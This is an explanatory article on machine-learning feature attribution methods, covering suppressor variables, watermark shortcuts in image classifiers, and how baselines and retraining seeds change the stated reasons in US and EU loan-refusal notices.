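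Hand-built networks may also behave differently from trained ones. Where features cancelled out, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients drop to zero.

### A feature that cancels noise

Even with a perfect model and a known formula, people can disagree about whether a feature should get any credit. Let $z$ and $d$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. A model has to predict $z$ from two measurements,

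$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The first feature, $x_1$, is a reading with noise in it, and the second, $x_2$, is the noise alone. The best model subtracts the noise from the reading, $f = x_1 - x_2 = z$, and is always right. Here $x_2$ is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the target that a good model still uses. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a patient's age is a suppressor used to adjust a blood pressure reading.

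The gradient is (1, −1) in every row, so by this measure the two features matter equally. If we shuffle $x_2$, the model subtracts the wrong noise half the time and is then off by 2, so the permutation importance of $x_2$ is 2. The Shapley values depend on how we fill in an absent feature:

| $z$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Shapley values, marginal removal | Shapley values, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
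| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) |

With marginal removal, $x_2$ gets all the credit in the second and third rows, although $x_2$ alone gives no information about $z$. With conditional removal, $x_2$ gets a score of 0 when $z = d$, because $x_1$ is then 2 or −2 and already determines $z$. When $z$ and $d$ differ, $x_1$ is 0, which is consistent with either value of $z$, so $x_2$ is needed to determine $z$ and gets a score of $z/2$. Conditional removal therefore reduces the credit for a suppressor but doesn't eliminate it.

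Haufe and colleagues argue that such credit misleads most people who use attributions. A doctor who sees a high score for $x_2$ may take it for a symptom of the disease. An engineer may take it for a spurious feature and remove it, which would raise the error of even the best retrained model from 0 to 0.5. If the feature is an applicant's sex, a high score might mean that the model discriminates, or only that it removes the effect of sex from another column. *Theoretical Behavior* and related work therefore propose a minimum condition for calling a feature important, which *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes as "a genuine statistical dependency" between the feature and the target.

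But the scores are supposed to describe the model, and the model does use $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ from −1 to 1 in the table lowers the output by 2, as the gradient predicts. A score of zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a certain column. The same 2021 paper recognizes a feature's influence on the model's decision as a separate meaning of importance.

The proposed condition also rules out too much. In the earlier product example, neither feature could count as important, although together they determine the target. Similarly, testing each column separately against the target can show that a column the model uses is uninformative by itself, but not whether the column cancels noise or takes part in an interaction.

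The dispute affects the faithfulness tests too. Hooker and colleagues had checked remove-and-retrain on an artificial table with 16 columns, of which they counted 4 as informative. They ranked the columns in exactly the wrong order and removed them starting with the top-ranked. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until the 12 uninformative columns were gone. They took this as proof that retraining makes the test give the right result.

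But those 12 columns are suppressors. Each column in the table has the form

$$x_j = \frac{a_j z}{10} + b_j\eta + \frac{\varepsilon_j}{10}$$

where the label depends on the sign of $z$, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the columns, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the column's own noise. The 12 columns have $a_j = 0$, so they say nothing about $z$, but they help the model to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. Up to a common factor, the best linear model gives them the weights

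$$-\,b_j\,\frac{a\cdot b}{0.01 + \|b\|^2}$$

which are almost never zero. Accuracy fell without retraining at least partly because the model was using these columns. A retrained model can cancel the shared noise with the four informative columns alone. Deletion without retraining was therefore right that the model used the 12 columns, and retraining was right that a model could do without them.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

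An attribution can also highlight a feature because it stands out in the input, regardless of its role in training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first version, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the second, half of each group had the watermark, and in the third, no image did. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

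| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally on both | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark equally on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks had learned to rely on the watermark, since their performance dropped when it stopped being a clue. An attribution that reveals this reliance should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the second group.

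Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, and took the absolute values of the scores. Pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance ($R^2$ of 0.45 to 0.67). Whether the network was trained with the watermark mostly on dogs or equally on both classes explained only 2% to 3%, so a user could hardly tell from the maps which networks relied on the watermark.

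The figure of 3% leaves out the networks that had never seen a watermark. With all three groups included, the training data explained 8% to 31% of the variation, and the attributions gave watermarks the most importance in the networks trained without them. Clark and colleagues' conclusion that the attributions mainly reflect the test image and are largely independent of the model goes further than their evidence supports. Watermarks lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without them from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85, so they did affect the outputs, and a map that highlights a watermark may be correct. The study compares the scores with the watermark's role in training, not with how much the watermark changed each output.

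The study is therefore strong evidence against using these maps to find shortcuts in image networks, but weaker evidence against using them on tables. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter that has learned to detect the edge of an ear may also respond to the edge of a watermark. In an ordinary network for tables, each column has its own weights, so the network can learn to ignore a column. In the linear task of the AGOP-IxG benchmark, the 15 irrelevant features were on the same scale as the others and made up 75% of the columns, but they received only 16% of the credit from SHAP, so the attributions clearly depended on what the network had learned.

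One of Clark and colleagues' results does have a direct counterpart in tables. When they inverted the colour code, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones, the networks performed just as well. But with some methods, including SHAP, the bright watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. This is because contributions depend on the distance from the baseline, and a bright pixel coded as nearly zero is close to a baseline of zero.

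The coding of a table column can have the same effect. Suppose a model's score is $2 + 3\cdot\text{owns}$, where the column is 1 for people who own their home and 0 for people who rent. With a baseline of zero, the column contributes 3 to an owner's score. If the column instead records renting, the same model is $5 - 3\cdot\text{rents}$, and the column contributes 0 to an owner's score. Using the column's average as the baseline gives the same contribution under both codings. If 60% of people own their home, the owner's contribution is $3(1 - 0.6) = 1.2$ with the first coding and $-3(0 - 0.4) = 1.2$ with the second.

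## Loan decisions: reasons that change when the model is retrained

A lender that refuses a loan often owes the applicant an explanation of that particular refusal. A global ranking of the credit model's inputs can't provide one. Income may be the most important input overall, yet the model may turn down a well-paid applicant because of missed payments.

The reasons for loan decisions should differ between applicants, but they can also differ for a single applicant. This can happen because analysts choose different attribution methods or baselines, or because the lender retrains the model with a new random seed and gets an equally accurate model that uses the columns differently.

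### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to receive them. The legislative history of the act's 1976 amendments includes short residence in an area and a recent change of job as examples (quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a passing score (America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*).

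The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, officially interprets these duties in *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the comment, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The comment adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

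The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, without requiring either. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

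A scorecard awards points for each factor separately and adds them up, so the comparison with all applicants gives exactly the Shapley values with marginal removal. In a model with interactions, a factor has no points of its own, so the lender has to choose an attribution method first.

Recent changes have left these duties in place. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal notices, including one on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but it did not withdraw the regulation or its interpretation. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed liability for disparate impact (unintentional discrimination through apparently neutral criteria), but the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page lists no change to refusal notices.

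The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

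The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers request a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. This right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems.

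None of these American or European texts names an attribution method, and they require slightly different things. The comparisons in the US interpretation give contributions measured from a baseline, while the Court's example concerns how the output responds to a change in the input. Contributions often fail to predict that response.

### Two applicants and three baselines

Suppose a lender uses the scorecard

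$$\text{score} = 10\cdot\text{income} - 20\cdot\text{missed payments} + 5\cdot\text{history}$$

where income is in thousands of dollars a month and history is the length of the applicant's credit history in years. The pass mark is 70. Applicant A earns $3,000 a month, has missed two payments and has a nine-year history, for a score of 35. Applicant B earns $4,500, has missed one payment and has a three-year history, for a score of 40. The lender refuses both.

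The table shows each applicant's contributions from income, missed payments and history, in that order, with three baselines:

| Baseline (average income; missed payments; history) | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants (4; 1; 8) | −10; −20; +5 | +5; 0; −25 |
| Applicants at the pass mark (5.5; 1; 7) | −25; −20; +10 | −10; 0; −20 |
| All approved applicants (7; 0.5; 9) | −40; −30; 0 | −25; −10; −30 |

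With all applicants as the baseline, the main reason is missed payments for A and a short history for B. Attributions are meant to show this difference, which the gradient would not show because it is (10, −20, 5) for both.

With approved applicants as the baseline, A's main reason becomes income. The same happens with applicants at the pass mark, so the two comparisons the CFPB accepts can give different main reasons. This may not matter for A, because the lender could list both income and missed payments either way. For B, however, income goes from counting in the applicant's favour to being the second reason for refusal.

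Changing the baseline shifts a feature's contribution by the same amount for every applicant. Approved applicants earn $3,000 a month more on average than applicants overall, so switching the baseline from all applicants to approved applicants lowers the contribution of income by 30 points. Low income will therefore appear in more notices, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

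A lender that used the average approved applicant as its baseline would need to show that the results were substantially similar to those of an accepted method, because this baseline is not one of the CFPB's two examples. Approved applicants include people who passed easily, so their average is a higher standard than the lender requires for approval.

*Deep Model Explainability*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit models, recommends comparing an applicant with a typical one rather than with a row of zeros, because a zero can carry information. A credit limit of zero, for example, is a bad sign. The chapter treats the typical applicant as the baseline that refusal notices require, but the CFPB's interpretation allows other baselines too.

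The chapter also suggests ranking attribution scores by absolute value to find the reasons for a refusal. This is a mistake, because the notice should include only contributions that lowered the applicant's score. If an applicant has a very long credit history and a low income, the history may have the largest absolute value, and the notice would then give the applicant's greatest strength as a reason for refusal.

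### When methods disagree about one applicant

Attribution methods can disagree about whether a feature was a reason for a decision. Suppose a lender rates each applicant's income and repayment record from 0 to 100. The model's score is the lower of the two ratings, and the pass mark is 60. One applicant is rated 40 for income and 50 for repayment, and the baseline is 80 for both.

| Method | Income | Repayment record |
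|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −40 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −25 | −15 |
| Occlusion | −10 | 0 |

As with $\min(x_1, x_2)$ earlier, integrated gradients assigns the entire drop to the input that is lower along the whole path, while Shapley values divide it. Occlusion gives income only −10, because increasing income to 80 raises the score only to 50.

A notice based on integrated gradients or occlusion would mention only income. If the applicant's income rating then rose to 80, the lender would still refuse the loan because of the repayment record. A notice based on Shapley values would be more useful to this applicant, though Shapley values fail in other ways on other models.

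Methods also disagreed on trained models in the film-review and health-survey studies described earlier. Even a single method can give different results if its baseline is a random sample. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads computed KernelSHAP 20 times for one network trained on measurements of breast tumours, using a different sample of 50 patients as the baseline each time. For 11% of the 435 pairs of features, the global order changed in more than a tenth of the runs. With samples of 200 patients, this fell to 4%. When they trained 20 different networks instead, the figure was 87%, so retraining the model affected far more pairs than resampling the baseline.

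### Equally good models with different reasons

Retraining can change the reasons because correlated columns are partly interchangeable. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's salary and $x_2$ their bonus, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the best possible model is $x_1 + x_2$, and that training with two different seeds gives

$$f_A = 1.2x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad f_B = 0.8x_1 + 1.2x_2$$

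Each model differs from the best one by $0.2(x_1 - x_2)$ in one direction or the other. The average squared difference is

$$0.04 \cdot 2(1 - 0.9) = 0.008$$

which is about 0.2% of the variance of the best model's output. A lender could hardly tell from the models' accuracy which one was better. The higher the correlation, the less it costs to shift weight from one column to the other.

Here are the contributions of salary and bonus for two applicants, measured from the average applicant:

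| Salary; bonus | Model A | Model B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1; −1 | −1.2; −0.8 | −0.8; −1.2 | −1; −1 |
| −2; −1 | −2.4; −0.8 | −1.6; −1.2 | −2; −1 |

Both models give the applicant in the top row a score of −2, but the main reason is salary in one model and bonus in the other. For the applicant in the bottom row, the main reason is salary in both. So some applicants' main reasons stay the same even when the global feature ranking flips.

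Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can avoid this conflict. They ask for a ranking of the features with three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up to the change in output.)

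The proof needs only two models that order a pair of features differently, such as $f_A$ and $f_B$. A complete ranking has to put either salary or bonus first. If it is also stable, it puts the same one first for both models, so it contradicts the attributions of one of them and isn't faithful.

The argument depends on whether such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favour either. Swapping the two features in one model then gives another model that is equally accurate but ranks them in the opposite order, and each order is equally likely.

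Columns in real data are rarely interchangeable, and a high correlation alone doesn't make their ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues tested 32,581 LendingClub loans, where applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Their order stayed stable because age contributed about three times as much. In the breast tumour data, by contrast, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time.

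Without random sampling of rows or columns, the gradient-boosting program that Caraker and colleagues used produced the same ranking for all 50 seeds. A lender can therefore make a ranking reproducible by fixing the procedure, but only until the data change. When they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 of the 435 pairs were unstable.

### How common is the problem?

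Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each, using different seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if the global order of at least one correlated pair was reversed in more than a tenth of the models. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for tables with fewer than 20 columns and 93% for larger ones.

The survey calls its 68% figure conservative because 20 models will often miss a pair of features that is only just unstable. But the figure could also be too high, because a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair. A pair whose order reverses in 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. With 30 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. The unstable pair may also consist of two unimportant features that would never appear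 in a refusal notice. The survey therefore shows that some instability is common, but not that most models have unstable top features.

The survey and the main theorem are about global rankings, in which each feature has one score for the whole dataset. The short proof also applies to a single row, as long as two equally good models order the features differently for that row. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for individual rows are on average at least as unstable as the global ranking, because averaging over rows reduces the noise in the scores without changing the gap between two features.

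But averaging can change the gap, so a lender has to check the individual rows. If salary matters far more than bonus for half the applicants and far less for the other half, the gap is large in every row but disappears in the average. The global order could then flip with every seed while each applicant's main reason stayed the same. Individual reasons can also be unstable when the global order is mostly stable. In the paper's test on newsgroup posts, only two pairs of words had an unstable global order across 50 models, but the most important word was unstable in 60% of the posts.

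The most relevant evidence comes from a simulation of 10,000 loan applications. The data had five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated columns. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 refused applicants. The main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of them, and the top two reasons depended on it for 71.8%.

An applicant may be counted in the 43.2% if just one of the 25 models gives a different reason, so the figure doesn't show how often any two models would differ. The most common swap, between salary and bonus, would also make little difference to a notice that cited low income. The result depends heavily on the set-up. In another of the paper's simulations, no reasons changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, but 20% changed at 0.3 and 28% at 0.9.

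The theorem, whose proof the Lean proof checker has verified, needs no assumptions about the type of model, but the paper's numerical predictions do. For gradient boosting, the paper predicts that the feature the trees happen to choose first will be $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as a feature whose correlation with it is $\rho$. This assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that the first feature captures all the information the two share. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.3, but the ratios of split counts in trained models were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

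### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose that analysts stop ranking every pair of features. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's attributions across them. If the gap between two features is not statistically significant given how much it varies between models, the analyst reports a tie.

The number of models needed depends on the pair. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between the two features' attributions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap across models. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, the analyst needs about

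$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. Twenty-five are enough if the gap is a third of the standard deviation. For the two measurements of tumour size, it was only 0.15 of the standard deviation, which calls for about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still flipped 29.8% of the time for this pair. The paper reports that the flips stopped at 50 models, but it had only 50 models to draw on, so there was only one average to look at.

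The same problem affects the simulated loans, where the paper reports that averaging made every applicant's main reason stable. A proper test would compare that average with the average from 25 new models. On real data from Taiwanese credit card clients, averages over 25 models flipped 4% of the time across correlated pairs, and 16% of the time for two of the monthly bills.

A tie also doesn't prove that two features matter equally. With enough models, even a tiny difference becomes significant and the tie disappears.

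### Does the average explain the decision?

The lender used only one of the 25 models to refuse the applicant. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one model serves a different purpose from explaining a group of models trained in the same way. They still recommend using the average across models for refusal notices, so a lender would report, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons.

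Averaging contributions over retrained models can misrepresent the lender's decision. Suppose that in the salary and bonus example the lender uses model A and refuses anyone with a score below −3.1. The applicant in the bottom row gets −3.2 and is refused, but the averaged contributions add up to −3, which would have been a pass. The problem is more serious if the lender's model ignores bonuses entirely, as a lasso regression might. The average would still give bonus some of the credit, so the notice could cite it as a reason. That would seem to conflict with the US requirement that reasons relate only to factors actually scored.

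One solution is to base the loan decision on the average output of 25 models as well. SHAP is linear, so the average of the models' signed SHAP values, computed with the same background data, is exactly the SHAP explanation of the averaged model. The explanation then describes the model that refused the applicant, and retraining all 25 models is less likely to change that explanation. DASH doesn't do this, since it leaves the lender's original model in place. Using the averaged model would require the lender to run and validate 25 models instead of one.

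Another option is to report correlated columns as a group, which Caraker and colleagues also suggest. For the applicant in the top row, salary and bonus together contribute −2 to the score under either model. This combined contribution is faithful to both models and stable, though less detailed. For other applicants, it can still differ between models. For the applicant in the bottom row, it is −3.2 in one model and −2.8 in the other.

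The theorem doesn't stop an auditor from finding out whether a lender's current model uses a suspicious column, such as postcode. Caraker and colleagues conclude that an audit for hidden discrimination is a coin toss if such a column is correlated with an innocent one of similar importance. Their conclusion holds for an audit that compares the ranks of the two columns and draws conclusions about every model the lender might train.

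Instability matters most to applicants when they reapply. The reason in the notice may be accurate for the model that refused them, but the lender may have retrained the model by the time they have acted on that reason and applied again.

### Models that people can read directly

A lender can avoid choosing an attribution method by using a model that doesn't need one, such as a scorecard, which shows how many points each factor is worth. The factors can have curved effects, as long as the model adds them up without interactions. With a single baseline, Shapley values, integrated gradients (if the curves are smooth) and occlusion then all give each factor the same attribution, which is the difference between the applicant's points and the baseline's points for that factor.

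Boosted trees beat linear models in Lundberg and colleagues' medical tests, which supports the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, but those tests didn't include additive models that allow curves. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who advocates readable models, argues that if a table allows many equally accurate models, there is a good chance that some of them are simple. If she is right, the abundance of good models that makes rankings unstable would also let a lender choose one that people can understand. The lender would still have to test on its own data whether a simple model is accurate enough, because a scorecard, for example, can't represent a rule such as "the lower of the two ratings".

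The reasons from a readable model can still depend on the baseline and the training seed. The scorecard at the start of this section gave different reasons with different baselines. The two models that ranked salary and bonus differently were both linear, and reading the weights 1.2 and 0.8 doesn't show that another seed would have reversed them.

Removing the duplication before training does help. Dropping one of two correlated columns may discard useful information, as Caraker and colleagues warn, so combining them can be safer. In the example, the lender could replace salary and bonus with their sum. This would not reduce accuracy, because the best model weights the two equally. Low income would then be the reason for refusing either applicant, however often the lender retrained the model.
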